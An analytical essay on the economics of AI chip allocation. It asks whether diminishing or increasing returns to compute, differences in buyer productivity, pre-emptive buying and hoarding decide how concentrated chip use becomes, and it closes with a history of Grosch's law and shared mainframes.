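# Do diminishing or increasing returns to compute decide how widely advanced chips are bought?

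## The claim and the concepts it needs

AI developers train and run their models on advanced chips, which are data-centre processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get. Nearly the whole world supply passes through the plants of one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. When a good is this scarce, some buyers go without, usually those who offered less. How widely the chips spread therefore depends partly on how much one more chip is worth to each bidder.

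According to the claim, many buyers continue to get advanced chips if returns to compute diminish, because an extra chip is worth less to an actor that already holds many and others can outbid it. If returns increase, an extra chip is worth more to such an actor, so a few actors can outbid everyone else and end up with most of the supply.

### Compute, training and inference

Chips matter for the compute they provide, which is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Analysts measure compute in arithmetic operations, in chips or in electric power. A simple count of chips is misleading because a new chip does far more computation than an old one, so Epoch AI and others convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak performance. The H100 was released in 2022 at about $34,000. A chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts,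 so a megawatt can run at most roughly a thousand chips. But two buildings with the same power can provide different amounts of compute, because some chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much per watt as its A100 of 2020.

Training makes or improves a model, and inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Frontier labs, which develop the most capable models (e.g. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), need chips for both, and many more for experiments that never become a product. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

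### Two firms and one chip

Suppose a firm with 1,000 chips and a firm with 10 are bidding for one more, and each firm's chips together earn $100,000 times the square root of their number. The small firm earns about $316,000, and an eleventh chip would add about $15,400. The large firm earns ten times as much, about $3.16 million, but its 1,001st chip would add only about $1,600. At any price between $1,600 and $15,400, only the small firm would buy the chip. It would keep winning later auctions until it had as many chips as the large firm.

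If the chips instead earn $1,000 times their number raised to the power 1.5, an eleventh chip adds about $4,900 to the small firm's earnings, while a 1,001st adds about $47,400 to the large firm's. The large firm can easily outbid the small one, and each chip it buys raises the amount it can offer for the next.

Marginal value is the value of one more unit, given what its holder already has. Returns to compute diminish when each unit adds less value than the one before, and increase when each adds more. The returns exponent is the power in the formula, which is 0.5 in the first auction and 1.5 in the second. Returns diminish when the exponent is below 1 and increase when it is above 1. At exactly 1, the two firms would make the same bid.

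Experience in most industries suggests that returns will diminish. In *Who will provide AI to the world?* (2023), Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a toy factory. At first, more workers make more toys. Then the floor gets cluttered, the company needs a bureaucracy to keep track of everyone, and eventually another worker adds nothing to profit. They note that diminishing returns normally limit concentration. They saw no sign of them in AI at the time, and thought nobody could tell whether they would appear. They expected this uncertainty to keep the number of large-model suppliers small, because only rich companies can afford to invest without knowing what the returns will be. On this argument, supply could become concentrated even without increasing returns.

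The auction also makes the strong assumption that both firms earn the same amount from a given number of chips. If the large firm had a much better model, it could earn more than its rival from the same number of chips. It would need to earn roughly ten times as much to match the small firm's bid in the first auction, and could then win despite its diminishing returns. A firm's bid therefore depends on how much it earns from a given number of chips as well as on whether its returns diminish or increase, so outbidding others does not by itself show that a lab has increasing returns.

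### Bulk discounts and falling average cost

People often confuse increasing returns with bulk discounts. A company that orders 100,000 chips may pay less for each than a company that orders 100, but the discount doesn't change what each chip is worth to the buyer. It may also disappear in a shortage, because a seller with more orders than chips has little reason to cut its price.

The other is economies of scale in the accountant's sense, a falling average cost. *AI and the Economy* (2026) explains that training requires a large investment up front, but the same model can then serve many customers at a low additional cost, so larger firms gain an edge as their average cost declines. If training costs $1 billion and each answer takes one cent of chip time, the average cost is $1.01 at a billion answers and two cents at a hundred billion. But the chip that produces the last billion answers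 does the same amount of work as the chip that produced the first billion, so the marginal value of an inference chip need not have risen. Falling average cost affects which firms can survive, but whether the survivors also outbid everyone else for the next chip depends on the marginal value of that chip.

### Four things that "returns to compute" can mean

So far "value" has meant dollars earned. Writers on AI use "returns to compute" for at least four quantities: the quality of a model, the revenue it brings in, the progress of research, and the lead over rivals. A chip can add a lot to one and almost nothing to another.

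In technical work, "returns" most commonly means model quality. Even in this sense, whether returns diminish depends on how quality is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the code every few hours and wants it to be right within that interval. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so she benefits less and less from better models as they approach that limit. The other wants a model that can finish the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate. Task length has no upper limit, so he keeps benefiting from larger models after she has stopped noticing the difference.

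Returns to compute can diminish without ever reaching a ceiling, so the absence of a ceiling does not imply increasing returns. Suppose that every doubling of task length takes ten times as many chips. Task length can then grow without limit, and the lab with more chips will stay ahead, but each extra chip adds fewer hours of task length than the one before, and the ten-thousandth adds far fewer than the tenth.

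A lab's revenue depends only loosely on the quality of its models. A lab that doubles the number of chips running an existing model can answer twice as many requests, and may earn twice as much, without improving the model. A slight gain in quality can also raise revenue a lot where customers care about small differences. Christian Catalini, in *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left*, gives the example of cybersecurity, where a small advantage makes a large difference to what customers will pay. He adds that in medicine, a patent can turn a tiny lead into a legal right to exclude others. Fogelson and colleagues consider the effect of compute on revenue a very important open question, since labs can sustain exponential spending only if their income grows fast enough to justify it. If income stops growing, the gap in compute between large and small developers may shrink.

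We can't work out what Anthropic would pay for another chip from its sales alone, because a chip that runs experiments earns nothing this year but may be worth more to its user than one that serves customers. According to the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

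Whether labs with more chips have an advantage in research is a separate question, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives arguments on both sides. Labs need large amounts of compute to test whether a new method still works at scale, and some inventions, among them the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Both facts favour labs that already have many chips. But a lab short of chips has to be efficient, and it can gamble on a risky idea that a richer lab would avoid because a failed run would cost the richer lab much more.

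The last meaning is advantage over rivals, where the value of a chip depends on what others hold. If every lab doubles its compute, models improve but no lab's position changes, whereas a lab that doubles its compute alone may move from second place to first. Fogelson and colleagues consider the extreme case of a government contract that goes entirely to whichever model performs best, even if its margin is tiny and further compute barely improves anyone's model. A curve relating a lab's own chips to its own performance can't capture this advantage, because a small purchase that moves a lab ahead of a rival can be worth more than a much larger one that leaves the order unchanged.

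A buyer's bid may depend on all four. A start-up that needs to cover next month's rent will look mainly at revenue. A lab with patient investors can pay for research results it hopes to sell years later, and a government may care most about staying ahead of another government. The evidence is most plentiful for diminishing returns in model quality, but those do not determine how any of these buyers will bid.

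### Three things that "widely bought" can mean

"Widely bought" also needs a definition, because one can count the owners of chips, the firms that use them, or the applications and people they serve.

Several kinds of organizations already own advanced chips. The largest owners include the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Epoch AI also lists businesses that buy their own chips for control or data privacy, research bodies such as the US national laboratories, and "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's name for investments supported by non-US governments. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies rather than states seem to own most of them, so a single cluster can count as both a sovereign project and a neocloud.

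A list of owners is a poor guide to who uses the chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. If five companies owned equal shares of the world's chips and rented all of them to one lab, the market would look healthy by the number of owners even though that lab had a monopoly on use. Conversely, a single cloud company could own every chip and rent them out in small lots to thousands of firms, many of them running open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

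Access to AI applications can spread even when ownership of chips doesn't. OpenAI serves around one billion people. If it took over most of the world's chips tomorrow, the number of people with access to AI might not fall, and could well rise. But the takeover would change who sets the prices and terms of use, and who decides how many chips go to customers and how many to the lab's own research. A person worried about access to AI and a person worried about control over it could therefore agree on these facts but disagree about whether chips had spread.

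The bidding argument is mainly about who uses chips. A cloud company that buys chips to rent them out can afford roughly what its tenants will pay, so its bid depends on how much they value the chips. The natural measure is therefore an actor's compute share, the fraction of the world's operating AI compute that it uses, whether owned or rented. Frontier labs did not yet hold a majority by that measure in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The boundaries between actors' shares are a matter of convention. When Amazon runs Anthropic's models on Amazon's chips for Amazon's cloud customers, the chip analyst Dylan Patel counts that capacity as Anthropic's, because the income counts as Anthropic's revenue even though the two companies share it.

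### Who expects what

Among those who expect dispersal, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) predict in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will let developers with small budgets build models nearly as good as the best. Catalini grants that scarcity may concentrate the market for a while but expects high prices to bring in new capacity later.

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel make the case for concentration in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. They expect the two labs to outbid other users because the labs earn more money from each unit of compute.

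These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Gundlach and his co-authors are writing about the quality of models and the two Patels about who can pay for gigawatts. Two labs could run most of the world's chips while a model trained on a modest budget did nearly as well as theirs on most tasks. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson have since narrowed their prediction. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which they co-wrote, they expect small developers to catch up in some domains and the largest to keep their lead in others, depending on how people value what the models can do.

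## How returns turn into bids for a limited supply of chips

Real buyers, unlike the two firms in the previous section's auctions, earn different amounts from the same number of chips. We can model the value a buyer places on an amount of compute C as a × C^b, where b is the returns exponent and a is the buyer's productivity, meaning how much it gets out of a given amount of compute. The buyers and prices in the examples below are illustrations, not estimates for any real company.

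### Dividing the supply when returns diminish

One more unit of compute adds about a × b × C^(b−1) to a buyer's value. When b is below 1, this marginal value falls as C grows, and the buyer stops bidding once it has fallen to the market price. Every buyer faces the same price, so bidding ends when their marginal values are equal. For two buyers with the same exponent, this means:

a₁ × b × C₁^(b−1) = a₂ × b × C₂^(b−1)

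The b in front cancels, and rearranging gives the ratio of their holdings:

C₁ / C₂ = (a₁ / a₂)^(1/(1−b))

Equally productive buyers buy equal amounts, whatever b is. But for any b between 0 and 1, the power 1/(1−b) is greater than 1, so it magnifies differences in productivity. The table shows what happens when one buyer is four times as productive as each rival.

| Returns exponent b | Leader's chips per chip of a rival | Leader's share against one rival | Leader's share against 100 rivals |
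|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 6 | 86% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 94% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 256 | 99.6% | 72% |

Returns diminish in every row. With 17,000 chips on sale and an exponent of 0.5, the leader would buy 16,000 and a single rival 1,000. If the rival earned $100,000 times the square root of its number of chips, as in the first auction, and the leader earned four times as much from the same number of chips, both would then value one more chip at about $1,580.

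Diminishing returns guarantee wide buying only if buyers are about equally productive. Dylan Patel and Dwarkesh Patel's forecast that two labs will outbid everyone else depends on differences in buyers' productivity (a) rather than on whether returns to compute diminish or increase (b).

How much more productive a leader must be also depends on the number of rivals. To hold half of all chips against a hundred equal rivals, it would have to be about 32 times as productive as each of them at an exponent of 0.25, ten times at 0.5, and about three times at 0.75.

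If buyers' exponents differ, extra supply can concentrate the market. When the price halves, a buyer with an exponent of 0.5 wants four times as many chips, and one with an exponent of 0.75 wants sixteen times as many.

All this assumes that buyers ignore their own effect on the price. A leader that takes 94% of the supply would surely notice that its own purchases raise the price it pays. In the example with 17,000 chips, its profit would be highest if it stopped at about 12,500, or 74%, and let the price fall. A dominant buyer therefore has a reason to buy less than the formula implies. In the models of pre-emptive buying discussed later, it also has a reason to buy more.

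### Exponents of 1 and above

As the exponent b approaches 1, small differences in productivity lead to large differences in how many chips each buyer holds. A buyer with a 10% advantage holds 2.6 times as many chips as its rival when b is 0.9, and nearly 14,000 times as many when b is 0.99. When b is 1, each chip adds the same amount however many the buyer already has. The more productive buyer can then buy every chip on sale by paying slightly more than each is worth to its rival.

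When the exponent is above 1, two buyers can still split the chips so that their marginal values are equal, but the split is unstable. If one chip changes hands, its new owner values the next chip more than before and the other firm values it less. Suppose two firms have 1,000 chips each, and each earns $1,000 times its number of chips raised to the power 1.5. Together they earn $63 million. One firm with all 2,000 chips would earn $89 million, so either could buy the other's chips for more than they now earn and still come out ahead.

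A less productive firm can win the bidding if it already owns many more chips than its rival. When the exponent is 1.5 and sellers release chips a few at a time, a firm with more than sixteen times as many chips as its rival will outbid it, even if the rival is four times as productive. If the whole supply had gone on sale at once, before either firm owned any chips, the more productive firm could have made the higher offer.

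Increasing returns in production aren't enough for this result. Krishna (1999), in *Auctions with endogenous valuations*, studied two identical firms that bid for many units of capacity sold in sequence. One firm ends up with all the capacity if final payoffs are convex, meaning that each further unit adds more to a firm's eventual profit than the last. Increasing returns to scale do not ensure convex payoffs, probably because a firm that produces more also pushes down the price of what it sells, so its profit can level off even while its production becomes more efficient. For AI, the relevant exponent is therefore the one for profit after competition. A lab whose models improve faster and faster with compute could still have an exponent below 1 if rivals force its prices down.

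### A minimum useful scale

Returns can also increase at first and diminish later. A large training run needs many chips working together, and a developer with too few can't attempt it. Suppose a buyer's first 1,000 chips earn nothing, and its total earnings are $100,000 times the square root of the number of chips above 1,000. Earnings per chip then peak at about $1,580, when the buyer has 2,000 chips. A buyer with fewer chips earns less per chip, so it can't afford to pay $1,580 for each one.

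A supply of 10,000 chips is enough for five such buyers. With 2,000 chips each, they earn $15.8 million in total, whereas a single buyer with all 10,000 would earn only $9.5 million, and ten buyers with 1,000 each would earn nothing. The chips therefore go to a few large buyers rather than to one or many. A supply of 100,000 chips would be enough for fifty buyers, but if the minimum scale had also risen tenfold, it would again be enough for only five. A growing supply spreads chips more widely only if it grows faster than the minimum scale.

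Rents give mixed evidence on whether each chip is worth more in a large cluster. Elon Musk said in December 2026 that rents for large clusters with fast connections were still rising steeply. They were falling mainly for clusters of under 5,000 GPUs with modest networking needs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Musk has an interest in high rents for large clusters because his company SpaceX rents out AI chips.

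SpaceX's own prices, however, had long been higher per chip for small clusters than for large ones. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that the company had asked $15 to $15.50 an hour for each Nvidia Blackwell chip in a small cluster. It then cut this to between $10 and $12, about what its largest customers paid. Small renters had been paying a premium because they had few alternatives, so the premium doesn't establish what a chip in a large cluster is worth.

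### Many applications, limited credit and growing supply

A lab usually has more than one use for its compute. If it spreads C evenly over n applications, each with the same productivity and exponent, the total value is n × a × (C/n)^b, or a × n^(1−b) × C^b. Under the allocation formula, it will then hold n times as many chips as a firm with one application. With sixteen applications and an exponent of 0.5, a lab gets four times as much value from the same compute as a firm with one, though it is no better at any single task. If it can keep opening new applications as good as the old ones, its overall returns don't diminish at all, even if returns within each application diminish quickly.

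Sixteen specialist firms would together bid for as many chips as this lab. Whether the chips go to one lab or to sixteen firms depends on who serves those applications better, which can't be determined from the returns exponent for each application.

The formula also understates the risk that small buyers will be priced out. When b is below 1, the first bit of compute has unlimited marginal value, so every buyer gets some at any price. Real buyers have a maximum price they will pay. A translation service that gains at most $2 from an hour on a chip will rent none at $5, and if rents are high enough, whole categories of application disappear from the market.

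Limits on borrowing can shut out buyers who would use a chip well. A start-up may value the next chip more than a large lab does but be unable to borrow the money to buy it. This seems to have mattered for most of 2026, according to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by 凤凰网. Large labs and hyperscalers, which could raise money more easily, locked nearly all new capacity into contracts of up to five years, and the market for leases shorter than three years almost stopped. Under such conditions marginal values do not become equal, and large buyers can hold more chips than the formula gives them.

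Supply responds to high prices, though slowly. By November 2026, contract rents for Nvidia's top B300 and GB300 chips had fallen by 10% in a month, which SemiAnalysis attributed to new capacity rather than weaker demand. An Nvidia programme with partner companies was adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX was building as much as 3 gigawatts. Another 300 megawatts became available because new US export rules displaced overseas tenants, so high prices don't explain all of the extra supply.

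In a growing market, a buyer can get more chips even as its share falls. JPMorgan estimates shipments of new AI chips at 10.1 million in 2025, 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, according to The Information, as quoted by Parekh. A buyer whose share fell from 10% in 2026 to 7% in 2027 would receive about 1.63 million chips in both years. If its share fell only to 8%, it would receive more chips in 2027 than in 2026.

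Growth on this scale doesn't fully protect small buyers, because a buyer whose own valuation hasn't changed will buy more only if the price falls. Suppose instead that two equal buyers, each with an exponent of 0.5, both find better uses for compute. One becomes twice as productive and the other eight times as productive, and the price rises by half. The slower buyer ends up with 78% more chips, even though its share drops from 50% to about 6%. But together they now want fifteen times as many chips as before. If supply grew by 43% a year, the rate implied by JPMorgan's estimates for 2027, it would take more than seven years to meet that demand.

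### Outbidding a newcomer

A firm can gain from a chip by using it, and may also gain because a rival does not have it. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery used this second idea to explain why a monopolist would buy up patents before a newcomer could get them. Rodriguez (1997) explains in *Auctions of Licences and Market Structure* that competition reduces an industry's total profit, so the monopolist loses more from a rival's entry than the rival gains, and will pay more to prevent entry than the rival will pay to enter.

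Suppose a market yields $9 billion to a monopolist but only $4 billion each to two competitors. These figures fit the standard model in which firms choose quantities and face a straight-line demand curve. A newcomer would pay up to $4 billion for the asset it needs to enter. The monopolist would pay up to $5 billion to keep its profit from falling to $4 billion, even if it never used the asset. This argument does not depend on increasing returns to compute. It holds even if the monopolist has no use for an additional chip, as long as that chip would let a rival in.

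This depends on there being only one established firm. In the same market, three competitors would earn $2.25 billion each, so if two firms were already established, a third would pay up to that much to join them. Each of the two would lose $1.75 billion from its entry, so neither would outbid it alone. They would gain by outbidding it together, but each would prefer that the other paid. Rodriguez finds that when several firms hold licences before an auction, newcomers win every new licence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all at the frontier, so if one of them bought chips only to keep out a fourth lab, it would also be paying to protect the profits of the other two.

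Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that invention is certain. Reinganum, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, questioned whether their result holds when it isn't. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, an arbitrarily small lead lets a firm shut out its rival in models without uncertainty, whereas pre-emption is impossible in models where past research doesn't affect the chance of a discovery. A firm that buys a chip is fairly certain to get it, but what a rival would have discovered with that chip is much less certain, and so is the benefit of keeping the chip from the rival.

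The assumption that fits chips worst is that owners can't resell what they buy. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that the argument works only if patent owners can't transfer their rights. If they can sell them, a newcomer that is better at developing the technology always wins the race. Chip owners can easily transfer access to their chips by renting them out by the hour.

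SpaceX does this with Anthropic and Google, renting chips to both although their Claude and Gemini models compete with its Grok models. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), another report in Chinese, puts Anthropic's payments at $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 and Google's at $920 million a month until June 2029. Anthropic accounted for nearly a third of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX evidently expected to gain more from renting to its rivals than from denying them these chips.

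Anthropic's lease is less secure than a purchase would be. After early 2027, it can be ended with 90 days' notice, which Parekh reports either side can give. SpaceX could therefore take the chips back if it began to lose more from a rival's progress than it gained from the rent.

### Cornering the stock

A buyer might instead try to buy the whole supply and resell only part of it. Stahl (1988), in *Bertrand Competition for Inputs and Walrasian Outcomes*, modelled merchants who bid for suppliers' stock to resell to consumers, with the highest bidder getting all of it. The outcome is the same as under ordinary competition if demand is elastic, meaning that raising the price reduces revenue, but not if demand is inelastic.

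For example, suppose the price consumers will pay is $10 minus $1 for every unit on the market. A merchant with four units collects $24 by selling them all at $6, but only $21 by holding one back. A merchant with eight units collects $16 by selling them all at $2, but $25 by selling five at $5 and holding back the other three. The merchants know this when they bid for the stock. *Competition for Scarce Resources* (Eső, Nocke and White, 2007) explains that Stahl's merchants then bid for the right to be a monopolist, and that their bids use up all the profit. The suppliers gain, and consumers pay the higher price.

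This model fits the chip market poorly in one respect, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon all supply chips and no single bid wins the entire stock. It is harder to tell whether demand is elastic enough to make withholding unprofitable. Parekh reports that rents for Nvidia's B200 chip rose by 48% between late August and late November 2026, while Anthropic's prices for model output fell by 49%. This would fit with lower prices greatly increasing use, but customers may have wanted more because the models had improved.

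Stahl also considered merchants who sign contracts with consumers before buying supplies. They always reach the competitive outcome, because a merchant who has promised delivery can't profit by holding stock back. A neocloud that signs up a tenant before ordering the chips is in much the same position, so the long contracts that shut small buyers out of the market in 2026 may have made it harder for cloud companies to withhold capacity.

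### Capacity that arrives in instalments

Factories deliver chips continuously, so a firm that wants to keep them from rivals has to outbid those rivals repeatedly. Krishna's *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations* (1993), which predates the paper on increasing returns with the same main title, showed that the usual argument for lasting monopoly can fail in this situation. Keeping a rival out today changes the cost of keeping it out tomorrow. This effect can be strong enough that the monopolist lets newcomers buy at every sale except the last. The outcome depends on when capacity arrives, how much comes early and how much later, how long the buying period lasts compared with the life of the industry, and how much firms discount future profits.

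Rodriguez extends the idea to licences, each of which lets its owner serve the entire market. If one licence is for sale, the monopolist with a profit of $9 billion pays $4 billion to keep the market to itself. If two are for sale, it pays $2.25 billion for the first, because a newcomer would expect another to follow and would bid only what it could earn as one of three firms. The monopolist then pays $4 billion for the second, which leaves it $2.75 billion, more than the $2.25 billion it would earn as one of three firms. With three licences, buying them all would leave it $1.31 billion, less than the $1.44 billion it would earn as one of four, so it gives up and newcomers take every licence. A government could therefore open a market by selling enough licences, though a seller who wants the most revenue will often prefer to offer as many as the monopolist will still buy.

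A single chip doesn't let a firm serve the whole market, so a firm that wants to block a rival only has to win enough chips to keep the rival below the minimum useful scale. This makes pre-emption cheaper than Rodriguez's model implies. Krishna's model is better suited to small purchases. It assumes that everyone except the monopolist takes the market price as given, which Rodriguez argues makes sense only if each unit is small compared with the market. Even a cluster of 50,000 chips is about 0.3% of the shipments JPMorgan expected for 2026. The assumption suits a small company that serves open-weight models at the going rate, but not a second frontier lab that sets its own prices.

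Growth in supply makes it very expensive to maintain a constant share of chips through repeated buying. A firm that bought half of all chips shipped in 2025 and 2026 would own about 13.2 million. To keep half of the three-year total, it would need to buy another 11.65 million in 2027, almost as many as in the previous two years combined. Five-year contracts make this easier because they let a buyer secure years of capacity in a single sale.

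### How identical firms can become unequal

The 2010 journal version of *Competition for scarce resources* shows, less intuitively, that identical firms with diminishing returns can end up as one large holder of capacity and a fringe of small ones. In its model, firms first compete for a fixed amount of capacity, and each unit goes to the firm that values it most. They then choose how much of an identical product to make, up to the limit set by their capacity.

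The result arises because the marginal value of capacity is U-shaped when there are two firms. A small firm uses all its capacity, and each extra unit adds less profit than the last. Once a firm has more than it wants to use, an extra unit adds nothing to its own output but still takes capacity from its competitor. Eső and colleagues show that each further unit adds more than the last to the gain from restricting the competitor. An actor can therefore have diminishing returns to using compute and increasing returns to withholding it.

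Suppose two firms sell in a market where the price is 12 minus total output, with one unit of output being what 100,000 chips can produce. Each firm's costs are half the square of its own output, so returns diminish. Up to a supply of 560,000 chips, the firms split the chips equally and use them all. Just above that, one firm drops to 200,000 chips and the other takes about 360,000 but uses only 333,000. Total output falls by about 5%, even though more chips are available. If supply grew to 800,000, the small firm would still have 200,000, and 267,000 of the large firm's 600,000 would be idle.

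Hoarding therefore begins when capacity becomes plentiful, because the firms then earn more if one of them keeps part of it off the market. When capacity is very scarce, they earn most by producing efficiently, which means splitting it equally. A fall in demand can have the same effect as a rise in supply, so the industry can become more concentrated in a slump. Eső and colleagues find that the large firm keeps a substantial share even with an unlimited number of competitors.

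They also find that the same division results if the firms bargain directly with one another. Resale gives less protection than Salant's argument might suggest, because trade moves chips to the firm where they add most to the industry's total profit. That may be a lab with better models or a firm that will leave the chips unused.

Several of the assumptions fit chips badly. Labs aren't equally productive, and they sell AI models of differing quality into many markets. Capacity arrives over years, but the firms in the economic model divide it all at once. Eső and colleagues acknowledge that selling capacity in small lots can prevent monopoly when returns are constant. A hoarder would have to outbid every rival for each lot, paying what a first unit of capacity is worth, while each additional lot added less to its own profit. Eső and colleagues leave open what happens in such a sale when returns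 diminish.

### The cost of holding chips that age

Chips may become obsolete in two years, unlike landing slots and diamonds, two of Eső and colleagues' examples of hoarded inputs. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the interval between chip generations at 18 to 24 months, so short that a chip due for delivery in a year could be out of date when it arrives. The same work describes speculative hoarding during the 2023 shortage, when the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000. A speculator buys chips hoping to resell them at a higher price, but a firm that wants to keep them from rivals must hold them while their value falls.

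Leaving rented chips idle is also expensive. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's older H200 chips, and Parekh reports that SpaceX then offered them to others at about $5 an hour each. Renting them all at that price and leaving them idle for a year would cost about $2.2 billion. A lab that wanted to keep chips from its competitors would have had a reason to renew. But Anthropic may have wanted newer chips instead, and holding H200s would do little to slow a rival that could rent GB300s.

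Other companies were also giving up capacity as supply loosened, although the model of identical firms predicts hoarding in those conditions. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said that some AI start-ups had signed up for more servers than they needed. These are small companies, though, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a dominant lab would do.

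A firm can also overbuy and still use everything it buys. Avenel and Christin (2011), in *Equilibrium strategic overbuying*, studied two firms that buy from the same supplier. They define overbuying as buying more when the supplier's capacity is limited than when it isn't, in order to exclude the competitor. This includes throwing away the surplus but doesn't require it. A frontier lab could use surplus chips for experiments, so keeping them from a rival would cost it only the difference between their price and what the experiments were worth. An outsider who saw those chips running at full load could not tell whether the lab had bought them for research or to keep them from a competitor.

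Such bidding can also increase the supply. Burguet and Sákovics (2017), in *Competitive foreclosure*, modelled firms that compete for inputs from several suppliers with limited capacity. The firms bid up the price of the input to shut out competitors, and in total they buy more of it than they would if they took its price as given. This offsets some of the loss of output caused by market power, and may offset all of it.

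## Earlier computing: when bigger machines were better value, and why that ended

In the previous section's auctions, every chip costs the same, so twice the money buys twice the compute. For much of the 1950s and 1960s, twice the money bought roughly four times the compute if the customer spent it on a single machine. This gave firms a reason to share a large computer rather than each buy a small one.

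### Grosch's law

The rule takes its name from the computer scientist Herbert Grosch, who published it in 1953. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes his example. A multiplication on a desk calculator cost about four cents, whereas the big machines of the day could do a million an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. To do a calculation ten times as cheaply, Grosch wrote, "you must do it one hundred times as fast". A machine that does 100 times as many calculations at a tenth of the cost for each costs ten times as much in total, so power rises with the square of cost:

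computing power = k × cost²

Suppose $10,000 a month rents a machine that can do 100 jobs. Two firms with one machine each can do 200 jobs in total. If they share a single machine that rents for $20,000, they can do 400, so each firm gets twice as much for the same money. Ten firms sharing a machine that rents for $100,000 could do 1,000 jobs each.

Under Grosch's law, spending M on a single machine buys k × M² of compute. If the value of an amount of compute C is a × C^b, then the value of that spending is a × k^b × M^(2b), which has increasing returns whenever b is above 0.5. A firm with a b of 0.75, for example, would have diminishing returns to compute, but the value it got from a machine would grow with the 1.5 power of the money spent.

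Such a firm would want a large machine but would gain less from each extra hour of its own work on the machine, so it might do better to sell some of the time to others. Grosch's law therefore favoured having few machines, but those machines could still have many users.

### The computing utility

Time-sharing made this practical by switching a computer so quickly between people at separate terminals that each could work as if alone on the machine. Many people in the industry expected computing to become a utility like electricity or the telephone, with large central machines serving customers over wires. Service bureaus already sold computer time and services to other companies. History of Computer Communications puts their number in 1966 at about 800, with revenues of $650 million, growing by 40% a year.

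In the same year, the US Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into computing and communications. Selwyn (1970), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, asked whether computing was a natural monopoly, an industry that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several, as John Stuart Mill had argued of London's gas and water in 1848. Selwyn studied 1,039 computer installations in the federal government and found that installations paying twice the rent had total running costs, including staff and supplies, only about 70% higher. If Grosch's law held, they got four times the computing power for 1.7 times the total cost.

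Yet most installed computers were small. Selwyn looked for an explanation in data on nearly 10,000 computers in manufacturing. In industries where plants were twice as large, the average computer was only about 35% more powerful. He inferred that firms with small plants were buying more power than they needed because large systems cost less per calculation. But these were averages per computer, so the same pattern would appear if large plants bought more machines.

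Thousands of firms had bought or rented their own computers despite strong economies of scale in hardware, and they had several reasons not to share. Managers liked the prestige of owning a computer, and they worried about the security of their records and about waiting their turn. Programs written for one machine usually wouldn't run on another. A shared system also needed telephone lines and its own software, and the software could cost as much as $6 million to write. Selwyn thought it was too early to regulate computing as a utility and recommended removing the barriers to sharing first.

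### Was the law true?

Knight (1966), in *Changes in Computer Performance*, made the first large test of Grosch's law. He estimated the speed of 225 computers from their hardware, weighting each type of operation by how often real programs used it. He also asked 43 engineers, programmers and other specialists how important memory was. He fitted a line relating rent to speed, with a separate level for each period so that technical progress would not be mistaken for an economy of scale. Rent rose with speed to the power 0.52 for scientific work and 0.46 for commercial work, close to the 0.5 that Grosch's law implies.

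Musgrave (1973), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Centers*, objected that before fitting the final line, Knight had dropped machines that seemed overpriced for their year. Musgrave also describes a 1966 test in which Solomon timed five models of IBM's System/360 on four kinds of work and related the times to monthly rent. Rent rose by about 40% for each doubling of speed at multiplying matrices, and by about 60% for each doubling at scanning data fields. The fit was very close, but there were only five machines, all priced by IBM, so the result may reflect the company's pricing more than its engineering.

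Knight had the same worry about his own data. Manufacturers knew Grosch's law and found pricing hard, so they may have used the law to set prices. In that case, his result would be weak evidence of what computers cost to build. It would still hold for customers, who had to pay those prices.

The law failed for the most powerful machines, because builders at the limits of the technology paid heavily for extra speed. By Knight's figures, IBM's Stretch of 1961 did scientific work 3.8 times as fast as IBM's 7090 of 1959, but cost 4.7 times as much to rent. Progress also reduced the advantage of spending more. Knight's equation implies that the scientific computing power available at a given rent rose about 120-fold between the early 1950s and 1962. A customer who waited about three years could get a fourfold gain without doubling the budget.

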